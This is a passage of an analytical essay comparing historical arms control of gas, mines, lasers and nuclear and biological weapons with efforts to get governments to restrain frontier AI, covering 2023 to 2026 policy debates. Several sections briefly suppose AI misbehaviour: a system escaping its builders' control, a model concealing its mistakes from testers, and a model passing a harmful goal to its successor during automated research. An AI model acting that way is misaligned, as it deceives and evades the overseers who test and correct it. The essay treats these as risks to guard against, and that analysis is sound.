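A very useful weapon thus divides states: those that expect to lead in it resist a ban, and those that expect to fall behind have a reason to want one. *The Purposes of Arms Control* would class the second group's aim as advantage. Pakistan's position on autonomous weapons fits this pattern, and Meselson used the same reasoning about biological weapons on behalf of the strongest state. But support from states that expect to fall behind doesn't bind those that expect to lead. The ban on expanding bullets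 probably lasted because Britain was almost alone in opposing it and could use other bullets. Several powers wanted aircraft, which had no substitute, and the ban on bombing lapsed.

### Military value, horror and moral cost

*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) reviews attempts to restrain weapons, from ancient bans on poison to the present. They argue that success depends on desirability and feasibility. Desirability is the balance between a weapon's military value and its "perceived horribleness". Feasibility depends on whether the rule is clear, whether armies can comply with it, whether states can check on one another, and how many states have to agree.

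Scharre and Lamberth's comparison of gas with nuclear weapons supports the idea that a weapon's military value usually matters more to states than its horror. Nuclear weapons cause more suffering than gas, but states have banned gas and kept nuclear weapons because nothing else does what nuclear weapons do. They accept that states can also ban a weapon that has military value. Even the threat of gas forces enemy soldiers into masks, which restrict their breathing and vision and spoil their aim.

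The feasibility conditions explain some failures that have little to do with motive. Complete bans on a weapon have generally worked better than rules allowing it against only some targets. Between the world wars, governments tried to limit what submarines and bombers could attack. But a submarine that surfaced to warn a merchant ship gave up its concealment, and a bomber crew often couldn't hit a factory without hitting the houses around it. Commanders began with some restraint and abandoned it when they found the rules unworkable. Whether an agreement is legally binding seems to have made little difference to compliance.

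The framework is less helpful for working out which argument moves states, because "horribleness" covers not only cruel wounds and civilian deaths but also the danger that a weapon will start an arms race or upset the social order. A surgeon appalled by crossbow wounds and a nobleman who fears that peasants with crossbows will kill knights would both count as finding the weapon horrible, but only the surgeon is making a moral argument. Scharre and Lamberth also say that in the heat of war armies hold back because they fear reprisals, not disapproval. That goes too far, because in some wars armies had gas and did not use it on enemies who couldn't retaliate.

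In *Moral Movements and Foreign Policy* (2010), the political scientist Joshua Busby asks when governments will make sacrifices for a moral cause. His cases are debt relief, AIDS, climate change and the International Criminal Court, not weapons. Busby expects a government to act readily when a demand fits its country's values and requires little sacrifice, and to refuse when the demand fits badly and requires a large one. When the demand fits but requires a large sacrifice, the result depends on gatekeepers, the few people who can block the decision. One of them was Senator Jesse Helms, who had led the opposition to the Chemical Weapons Convention. In 2000 the singer Bono persuaded Helms to support debt relief for poor countries, partly by appealing to the Bible.

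Busby's account helps explain two American decisions of the 1990s. The public disliked both blinding lasers and mines, but giving up the laser meant little loss, and Perry could overrule the army, which wanted it. Mines mattered more to the serving commanders, and Clinton would not overrule them. However, Busby's cases rarely involved a state's survival. A gatekeeper who can be persuaded on debt relief may still refuse to move on defence, as Helms did on chemical weapons.

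### When states need to check on one another

Many weapons are expensive enough that both sides would gain by limiting them, even without a moral argument, yet states seldom do. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that letting inspectors in could remove the fear of secret cheating, but states resist because inspectors who can find hidden weapons also learn other things, such as where to bomb and which units are weak.

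The earlier model of reciprocity can show the problem. Let q be the chance each year that a cheating state gets caught. Holding back then pays as long as

q ≥ (1 − δ)(T − R) / [δ(R − P)].

With the payoffs used before (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1) and a government that gives next year four fifths of the weight of this one (δ = 0.8), an agreement can hold only if the chance of detecting cheating is at least one in four. If an invention raises T to 9, the chance must be at least three in four. If any inspection thorough enough to catch more than half of all cheating would also reveal to an enemy how to win a war, the agreement is possible when T is 5 but not when T is 9, even though both states would still prefer it to an arms race.

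Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in three settings that account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, but it looked guilty because it obstructed the most intrusive inspections. Saddam Hussein thought the United States would use the information from them to overthrow him. Between the world wars, France would not accept limits on land and air forces without inspections, and Britain would not accept inspections that might expose its weaknesses. The naval powers did agree to limit battleships, which spies could count.

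Their model assumes that a state wants the weapon. They set aside the case where it doesn't as uninteresting, because no deal is needed. For this comparison it is the most interesting case, because it explains why the United States could accept a biological weapons treaty without inspectors. The laser and mine bans have no standing inspectorates either. Verification is therefore necessary mainly when each state's restraint depends on that of others, and there is less need for it when a state is persuaded, on moral or military grounds, that it doesn't want the weapon.

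Inspection also does not guarantee compliance. An essay for the Hoover Institution describes the chemical weapons ban as a taboo reinforced by monitoring, but Syria kept undeclared sites for years while inspectors were asking about them.

How hard a technology is to inspect depends partly on its civilian uses. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) classifies technologies by how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use, and by how widely armed forces and industry use them. Wide use matters because inspectors of a common technology see more secrets. Battleships are easy to tell from cargo ships. Nuclear plants are harder to classify, but they stand apart from the rest of the economy, so states can admit inspectors without exposing much else. Drones and cyber weapons are hard to tell from civilian products and are used almost everywhere, which puts them in what Vaynman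 and Volpe call a "dead zone" for agreements.

The same technology can move between categories. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a ballistic missile freeze, partly because rockets for war and for space still looked alike. By the 1970s the missiles stood in underground silos at isolated sites while space rockets launched from above ground, and the two governments agreed to limit missiles. Their political relations had also improved, so the change in technology was only part of the reason.

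Vaynman and Volpe took more care than most to avoid studying only successes. They combined several existing lists of military technologies, checked them against the text of every arms control agreement from 1816 to 2010, and identified 24 technologies, including some that few people associate with arms control, such as machine guns and torpedoes. But they included only weapons that states had put into service, which excludes the most complete form of restraint, where every government declines to build a technology.

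### The technologies nobody built

Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar who works on AI governance, has collected examples of technological restraint. By his count, governments considered or began between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological weapons, which would have scattered radioactive dust, even though an attempt to ban them by treaty had failed. Edward Teller's proposed ten-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, was never built. The list also includes civilian projects such as French hovertrains and an early Soviet computer network.

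Maas argues that we underestimate how often restraint happens, because unbuilt technologies leave little evidence for historians and people tend to assume that cancelled projects could never have worked. The warning is fair, but many of these projects probably were impractical, and Maas presents the survey as preliminary. Maas attributes most of the cases to cost, technical doubts, rivalry between departments, or a change of government. Moral concern, treaty commitments or public pressure seem to have been decisive in only a few. If that pattern holds, moral argument plays a larger part in the famous cases than in restraint generally, since no campaign is needed to stop a project that is cancelled for budgetary reasons.

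### Which states join bans

Statistical studies can compare far more states than a table of seven cases, but they can't show how decisions were made inside a government. In *State commitments and inhumane conventional weapons*, Karlas (2023) argues that constructivist accounts of the treaties on mines, cluster munitions and other conventional weapons have a weakness, because all governments heard the same global campaigns and the campaigns therefore cannot explain why only some joined. Karlas argues that democracies and states whose neighbours have joined tend to ratify, while states in dangerous surroundings delay or stay out.

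*Why do states commit to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons?* (Mathy 2023) reached similar conclusions about the nuclear ban treaty after comparing 197 states, of which 68 had ratified it at the time. States were likely to join if most of their regional partners had signed, they already belonged to a nuclear-weapon-free zone, and they neither had nuclear weapons nor relied on an ally's. Of the 83 states that met all three conditions, 70 had signed or ratified. Among the 44 that had nuclear weapons or an ally's protection, only Kazakhstan had ratified. Pressure from neighbours therefore worked where states could join without giving up any security.

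The study found no sign that having a local partner organisation of ICAN made a state more likely to ratify. Campaigners may still have had an effect. Well over 400 of ICAN's 650 partners were in the United States or its allies, where governments were hardest to persuade, and the campaign had already helped to bring the treaty about. The effect of neighbours is uncertain too. States in the same region often have similar enemies and alliances, so they may ratify because their interests match rather than because they influence one another.

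Who proposes a restriction may also matter. According to Peace Research Center Prague, Tobias Risse found that democracies support conventional arms control whoever starts it, but support nuclear arms control only when democracies lead. Members of the nuclear ban treaty also disagree about its purpose. *Regional socialization and disarmament preferences* analysed what participants said at meetings in 2022 and 2023, and placed them on a scale from seeing disarmament mainly as a security problem to seeing it as a humanitarian one. Some supporters of this moral treaty evidently want it for their own safety.

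### Who decides what a weapon is worth

All three explanations treat military utility as a fact that governments discover and then act on. In several of these cases, people argued about utility, and the argument helped change policy. Blagden's study and the Canadian one reached different conclusions about mines partly because the first covered whether mines decided wars and the second whether they slowed an enemy down. The choice of which question to put to the generals was not purely military, since the ICRC had humanitarian reasons for the one it chose.

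Moral condemnation can also lower a weapon's value directly, as it did with gas, which armies neglected in their training, and with biological weapons, whose most promising use would have caused outrage. Scharre and Lamberth recount that Germany withdrew a saw-toothed bayonet during the First World War after reports that French and British troops tortured and killed prisoners found carrying it. The enemy's revulsion, justified or not, had made the bayonet dangerous to carry. A German officer could have opposed it purely out of self-interest, but only because others thought it barbaric.

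This complicates the test of timing set out at the beginning. If a government changes its policy after lowering its estimate of a weapon's usefulness, self-interest seems to explain the change, but we also have to ask why the estimate changed. For mines, it fell in the 1990s because campaigners gave officers a reason to re-examine old evidence, and rose after 2023 because the war in Ukraine provided new evidence. Retired officers joined the argument both times. American generals signed the letter against mines in 1996. Policy Exchange's *The Ottawa Treaty and Convention on Cluster Munitions* reports that former senior officers and defence ministers in Finland signed a petition on leaving the treaty before the government said in December 2024 that it was considering doing so.

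We can tell a moral argument from a self-interested one when somebody makes it, but we often can't tell how much each contributed to the result, because the moral argument may have worked by changing estimates of a weapon's military value. Moral arguments can change those estimates only so far. Gas, mines and blinding lasers had mixed military records or none, which left room for doubt about their value. Campaigners have had much less success attacking the belief that nuclear weapons keep their owners safe, since nobody can test how the Cold War would have gone without them. Each month of fighting in Ukraine gives armies fresh evidence of what drones can do.

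## Presenting AI safety concerns to governments

The governments best able to limit advanced AI expect it to make them richer and stronger, so advocates of limits face much the same difficulty as the campaigners against autonomous weapons. AI is also mainly a civilian technology. A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, build the most capable general-purpose systems, known as frontier models, and sell them to millions of customers. Since 2023, scientists, executives, churches and campaigners have presented governments with several different arguments for restraint, and governments have accepted some much more readily than others.

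### Five arguments and four governments

Governments accept most easily that their enemies might misuse AI. In July 2023 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told a US Senate subcommittee that within two or three years AI might enable many more people to carry out biological attacks. That October President Biden ordered developers to report the safety tests of their most powerful models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but his administration's AI plan that July still called for testing models for national security risks. Britain founded an AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025 to emphasise crime and national security. Under the EU's 2024 AI Act, developers of the most capable models must assess severe risks, including help with weapons and cyberattacks. China's official 2024 safety framework lists similar dangers.

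The argument from misuse gives a state more reason to restrain others than itself. In November 2026 the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The same week, the US government tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad.

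A warning that people might lose control of AI applies to every state, including the one that builds it. In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement by the Center for AI Safety that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. That November, at Bletchley Park in England, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States, China and Britain, acknowledged that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or not, but they did not agree to any limits.

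Their positions have since moved apart. The EU has gone furthest in law, and its 2025 code of practice for frontier developers treats loss of control as a risk they must assess. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, has called for a global pact on the principle that humans must always control AI (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). China's leader, Xi Jinping, made a similar appeal when he met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, asking for closer coordination on security risks to ensure that AI "always remains under human control" (Xiong, 2026, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*).

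Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that he warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation. But he accepted that the technology had harmful elements that people must manage carefully, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The same article noted that the Chinese foreign ministry's account described no specific safety mechanism. Xi's appeal for safety cooperation may be sincere, but he gave up little by making it, since rules that slow the leading country would suit one that is behind.

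The argument from instability is that AI could make rival states fear one another enough to start a war. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a state would sabotage a rival's AI project before it let that rival become dominant. The instability argument has produced the nearest thing to a US-Chinese understanding on AI, the November 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Britain, France and the United States had already made the same commitment in 2022. The EU has left military AI to its member states.

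After Xi visited Washington in September 2026, both governments announced a channel for handling AI incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). The White House also announced a regular dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). Within a week, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). In November, however, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that AI should never launch a major military operation without human involvement. Xinhua's report of the meeting (edited by Xiong) mentions Xi's general call for human control but not that agreement.

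Like the ban on blinding lasers, these promises rule out something neither army wants, since no general benefits from a machine that can start a war without orders. They may still be useful in a crisis, but they do not limit how capable either country's AI becomes.

Economic and legal arguments have had mixed results because governments also consider the cost of rules. In September 2025 the American senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced a bill to let people harmed by AI systems sue the developers under product liability law. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that he considered burdensome. From 9 December 2026 EU members must apply new liability rules that cover software, but the European Commission dropped a separate AI liability proposal in 2025. China's 2023 rules make companies responsible for what their public chatbots produce, while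 a British white paper that year left AI to existing regulators to avoid burdening firms. At Asilomar the lawyers frightened scientists who might have had to pay damages themselves. A government, by contrast, does not pay when a company loses a lawsuit, and it collects taxes when the company does well.

Moral arguments have come mostly from churches and civil society. Two days after his election in May 2025, Pope Leo XIV told the cardinals that AI posed "new challenges for the defence of human dignity, justice and labour". The same month, two American evangelical leaders, Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, wrote to Trump that they wanted powerful AI tools but not autonomous machines that nobody could control. They also wanted the United States to win the AI race, so their moral concern did not require him to give up that ambition. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign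 group, published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it would be safe. Signatories included scientists, clergy and politicians from left and right.

Governments have answered moral appeals about AI mainly with principles. In September 2024 the United States, Britain and the EU signed a Council of Europe treaty on AI and human rights, which exempts activities that protect national security. China promotes what it calls people-centred AI. The EU's AI Act does prohibit a few practices, such as scoring citizens by their social behaviour, because they violate people's rights. The UN's 2024 Declaration on Future Generations recognises duties to people not yet born but limits no technology. Moral concerns have not led the United States, Britain, the EU or China to stop developing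 more capable AI.

### Warnings from the companies

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of the leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but did not ask for a pause.

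The employees asked for the means to slow down together because, they said, every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Unlike the signatories of the Berg letter, they did not offer to stop their own work. Their request was based on reciprocity, though the concern behind it may be moral. One signatory, John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted the companies to begin designing mechanisms for slowing down together voluntarily, before the government became involved.

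On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within hours, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the general direction. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, replied that the companies didn't need Washington's permission to slow down (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*). ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that neither Trump nor Congress was in a hurry to act.

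Trump and six companies signed an accord at the White House on 29 September. It covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). The accord has no legal force (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, 2026), but Trump described it as "morally binding" (webindia123, *Trump signs "morally binding" agreement on Super Intelligence with tech czars*, 2026). Basu summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" (*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026).

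Amodei tried again on 30 November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, tests and audits, independent evaluators inside the companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and measures to pace the whole frontier. VandeHei and Allen report that a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and that the government could block training or releases. Amodei considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". His case for restraint therefore depends on the United States keeping its lead, and the need to keep that lead is also the main argument against restraint.

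Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry obtains rules that protect it from competitors. He argued that small companies, unlike large laboratories, cannot absorb the fixed costs of compliance. If audits and evaluators cost $20 million a year, for example, a company with sales of $20 billion would spend 0.1 per cent of its sales on them, while a start-up with sales of $20 million would spend all of its sales. Sacks added that the rules might suit a company with one family of models, but not the many small custom models that businesses use.

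This is a serious objection to some ways of writing the law. Legislators could meet it by exempting small developers, as the EU in effect does by applying its strictest duties only above a threshold of computing power. But an exemption would leave out smaller models, which also worry safety advocates, especially when anyone can download and alter them. The objection doesn't address whether people can control the largest models. American chemical manufacturers supported the Chemical Weapons Convention partly to protect their exports, but that didn't make it a bad treaty.

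The companies' conduct is better evidence of whether they believe their own warnings. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had recently postponed model releases and started pre-training, the first and longest stage of building a model, six weeks late. Delay costs money in a competitive market, although six weeks is a modest sacrifice for someone who thinks humanity might lose control. In his September reply, Sacks also ignores competition. A company that slows down alone may lose its customers to a less careful one, which is why the employees and Amodei want rules that apply to everyone.

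Politicians have reasons to distrust AI executives who warn about AI. When an executive calls a product dangerous but keeps selling it, officials may suspect that the executive is exaggerating or trying to hinder competitors. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that lawmakers and White House officials now saw the industry's leaders as a political liability. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) described a "chilly reception" for Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic, though OpenAI asked for limits of its own on the same day. The retired generals who opposed antipersonnel mines were more persuasive because they had long experience using the weapon and had nothing to sell.

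Congress may become more receptive to AI safety concerns. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects AI regulation to change when Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027. Democratic leaders have joined calls for an AI bill, but the White House may resist it. Republicans have followed Trump in opposing regulation, so the argument that persuades the president may matter more than the one that persuades Congress.

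### Which warnings persuade people

Experiments on public opinion offer some guidance. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi report three experiments with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its present harms to society, or emphasised its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms. Participants remained much more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe.

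This finding weakens the complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from problems such as bias and misinformation. It also suggests that campaigners can raise concern about losing control of AI. But people who are concerned may still reject a limit that requires sacrifices. In Horowitz's experiments on autonomous weapons, support rose when people heard that other countries were developing them, and a government opposed to AI limits would certainly mention China.

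Experiments on officials are rarer. In one published in 2023, Kaylyn Jackson Schiff and Daniel Schiff emailed more than 7,000 American state legislators about AI policy, sending some a story and others expert information. Both messages drew more engagement than a plain one, and the story did about as well as the expert information. This suggests that a good example is worth including in a briefing. However, the experiment did not test warnings about loss of control, and a legislator who follows a link in an email has not committed to doing anything.

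Sagan and Valentino's 2025 experiment on nuclear weapons may be a better guide to debates in which the other side responds. In that experiment, the warning about setting a precedent withstood counterarguments best. The equivalent for AI would be a warning that rivals will copy whatever safety standards the leading country sets. Researchers could test whether this warning still persuades people who also hear the reply that China will go ahead anyway.

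### How AI compares with the earlier cases

AI's expected usefulness is the biggest obstacle to restraint. Scharre and Lamberth review two lists of the conditions under which states accept limits on weapons, by Crootof and by Sean Watts, another legal scholar. Both lists treat a weapon's effectiveness as the main obstacle to limiting it. Watts adds that states resist giving up what their forces already use widely. By these standards, frontier AI looks much more like nuclear weapons than like the biological weapons and blinding lasers that the United States gave up. Unlike any weapon, it may also cure diseases and make whole economies more productive.

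A handful of companies in two countries now do most frontier AI development, and this small number makes an agreement easier. Scharre and Lamberth note that the United States and the Soviet Union reached several agreements despite their hostility. But the number of leading developers may grow, because each advance becomes cheaper to reproduce. An agreement that covered only today's leaders might soon need more members.

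Recombinant DNA is the closest precedent for restraining a technology with civilian benefits as large as AI's. The prospect of profit weakened support for a ban more than it weakened support for precautions, which suggests that governments will find it easier to require tests and waiting periods than to stop AI development. The comparison is limited because biologists relaxed their rules after learning that the danger was smaller than they had feared, whereas AI might prove more dangerous than expected at a time when far more people depend on it.

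Limits on AI are harder to verify than limits on most weapons. Frontier training currently needs huge numbers of specialised chips in buildings that use a lot of electricity, which inspectors could find and perhaps count. But the same chips serve ordinary customers, and better methods reduce the number a developer needs. Amodei's waiting period would also be hard to verify, because anyone can see when a company releases a model, but only someone with access to its internal systems can tell whether it is already using that model to build the next. That is probably why his plan includes evaluators inside the companies. But an American evaluator inside a Chinese laboratory would learn its secrets, which would give Beijing a reason to refuse, as other governments have had with weapons inspectors.

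### Can a warning make the technology more attractive?

People who warn that a technology could be overwhelmingly powerful may persuade a government to build it first. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, mostly the work of the physicist Leo Szilard, telling President Roosevelt that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs and that Germany might be pursuing them. Roosevelt set up a committee that grew into the American bomb programme. Szilard later tried and failed to stop the bomb being used on Japanese cities. Warnings can also draw armed groups to a weapon. In a 1999 memorandum, al-Qaeda's Ayman al-Zawahiri wrote that the group had noticed chemical and biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make.

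The AI debate shows signs of this effect. Trump has adopted "super intelligence" as the official name for AI because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound "fake". He uses the term to advertise an American strength, whereas safety researchers had used "superintelligence" for the systems they feared most. Bessent cites the danger of Chinese models as a reason to stay ahead.

The usual reply is that nobody wins by losing control. If an AI system escapes the people who built it, their country gains no advantage, and every other country suffers too. The earlier model of reciprocity shows what this reply requires. Let the gain from racing ahead while the rival holds back (T) be 9, and the value of mutual restraint (R) be 3. Now suppose that racing carries a chance x of losing control, an outcome worth −50 to the state. Racing is then worth

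9(1 − x) − 50x,

which falls below 3 once x exceeds about 10 per cent. A government that puts the chance at 1 per cent expects 8.41 from racing and will race. One that puts it at 20 per cent expects −2.8 and will prefer the agreement.

Two governments can therefore agree that losing control would be a disaster and still disagree about whether to race, because they differ on how likely it is. Carl Sagan's argument from nuclear winter had the same structure, and it lost most of its force when other scientists disputed the size of the effect. The calculation also assumes that the rival holds back. Shared danger is a strong argument for a mutual agreement but a weaker one for stopping alone, because a government that stops while its rival races remains exposed to much of the danger and gives up its chance of winning.

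Campaigners can reduce the risk of encouraging a race by describing how AI fails instead of how powerful it could become. An official who hears that AI will soon give one country control of the world has a reason to want it, whereas hearing that a model concealed its mistakes from its testers is a reason to delay using it. Evidence of unreliability also casts doubt on how useful AI is, much as the ICRC cast doubt on the usefulness of mines by asking whether they had ever worked. As with autonomous weapons, however, the objection lasts only until engineers fix the fault.

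### Reassuring a rival

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) starts from the possibility that rivals might attack the United States to stop it from developing powerful AI first. A government might start such a war if it believed AI would give the United States a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough power to get its way indefinitely, even against opponents with nuclear weapons. Patell and Guest think it far from clear that AI could provide this, but the belief alone might be enough to lead to war. Private ownership of the technology might not reassure a rival government. After Google DeepMind's AlphaGo reached superhuman strength at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

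Patell and Guest use "restraint" to mean the United States choosing not to threaten its rivals' survival even if AI made that easy, a narrower sense than deciding not to build a technology. They argue that this would benefit the United States, because a war with another great power would do the country severe harm even if it won. They cite periods in the Cold War when Washington designed its nuclear forces to keep relations stable rather than to win a nuclear war.

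Such a promise is hard to make believable. A public promise helps only if the United States would lose more than it gained by breaking it, and a decisive advantage could make the gain enormous. That advantage could also free the country from the pressures that restrain it now. Leaders also change, and may want more as their power grows. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary.

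The history of other weapons supports these doubts. Many people in the Soviet biological weapons programme did not believe Nixon's renunciation of such weapons, although it was genuine, and the United States ended its restraint on antipersonnel mines with a single memorandum.

Patell and Guest answer that a rival doesn't need complete reassurance, because it is uncertain about several things at once. Suppose Chinese leaders think there is a 50 per cent chance that AI can provide a decisive advantage, a 50 per cent chance that the United States would then get it, and a 40 per cent chance that the United States would use that advantage to destroy their state. Multiplying these gives a 10 per cent risk of destruction. If the leaders would go to war over any risk above 8 per cent, measures that reduced the 40 per cent chance to 30 per cent would lower the total risk to 7.5 per cent, enough to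 prevent war.

Nobody can measure such probabilities, but the example shows why an imperfect promise could still prevent a war. Patell and Guest consider measures such as writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specifications that guide a model's behaviour, and changing how government staff may use the most capable systems. Their argument suits a holder state better than most arguments do, because Washington can accept it without deciding that AI is useless or immoral. But it does not address loss of control, since a country that means no harm can still build a system it cannot manage.

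### One risk, three audiences

The risk that AI will take over AI research shows how the same concern might be presented to different governments. Amodei observes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models already write most of the code at major AI companies. The next step is for a model to choose and run the experiments that produce its successor, which could then do the same work faster. People would have less time to examine each model, and a model that had acquired a harmful goal might pass it on to its successor before anyone noticed. The proposed limit is a period of testing before any developer lets a new model work on the next one.

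In Washington, an advocate could argue that an AI system its makers can't control is not an asset to the United States, and that a short testing period would protect the country's lead from a disaster it caused itself. The proposal would also apply to China and would leave chip controls in place. Like the argument made before the renunciation of biological weapons, this one appeals to self-interest by questioning the technology's usefulness. The advocate could also propose a right to withdraw if others abuse the agreement, since a written promise of that kind won over the Republican leader when the Senate voted on the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997.

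The weakness of comparing AI to biological weapons is that American officials in 1969 already thought those weapons were nearly worthless, whereas the present administration regards leadership in AI as a defence. An advocate of restraint would have to change that view first. Evidence from government laboratories or military testers might do this better than an essay by an AI company's chief executive, because the laboratories and testers don't stand to gain from rules that burden the company's competitors.

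In Beijing, the same advocate could start from Xi's demand that AI remain under human control. An American system that escaped control could harm China, and only an agreement can protect China from that. A mutual testing period would also slow the leading country more than its followers. Governments that expected to fall behind have often supported limits. Moscow accepted the 1963 test ban when it too wanted to ease tension.

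Chinese officials would have good reason to distrust the offer. Amodei wants to coordinate with China, but also to maintain export controls and stop authoritarian states from building powerful AI first. Chinese officials may see this as an attempt to keep China permanently behind. The Soviet Union objected on similar grounds to the 1946 Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy, under which the United States would have kept its bombs until inspections were working. American officials also have reason for distrust, because the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its biological weapons programme. An agreement would probably need to begin with something each side can check without entering the other's laboratories, such as incident reports exchanged through the new channel.

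The argument can be more openly moral when it is made to a middle power such as Canada, which has no leading AI company. Canadians would bear the consequences of an AI failure in California or Beijing without having had any say. Paul Berg had the same concern about imposing risks on others when he postponed his experiment in 1971. Canada also has an interest in preventing such a failure, and a government with no frontier programme loses little by saying so. Canada's leadership on antipersonnel mines shows that a middle power can organise a treaty when the great powers refuse.

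A treaty among countries that do not build frontier AI would do little to slow those that do, just as the nuclear ban has done little to restrain nuclear-armed states. Canada has reason to stay out of such a treaty because it depends on the United States for its defence and much of its trade, and most American allies stayed out of the nuclear ban for similar reasons. Some middle powers have more influence over AI than they had over nuclear weapons. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips, so the Netherlands could in principle make exports of those machines conditional on safety rules. So far it has used this power mainly to restrict sales to China, under American pressure.
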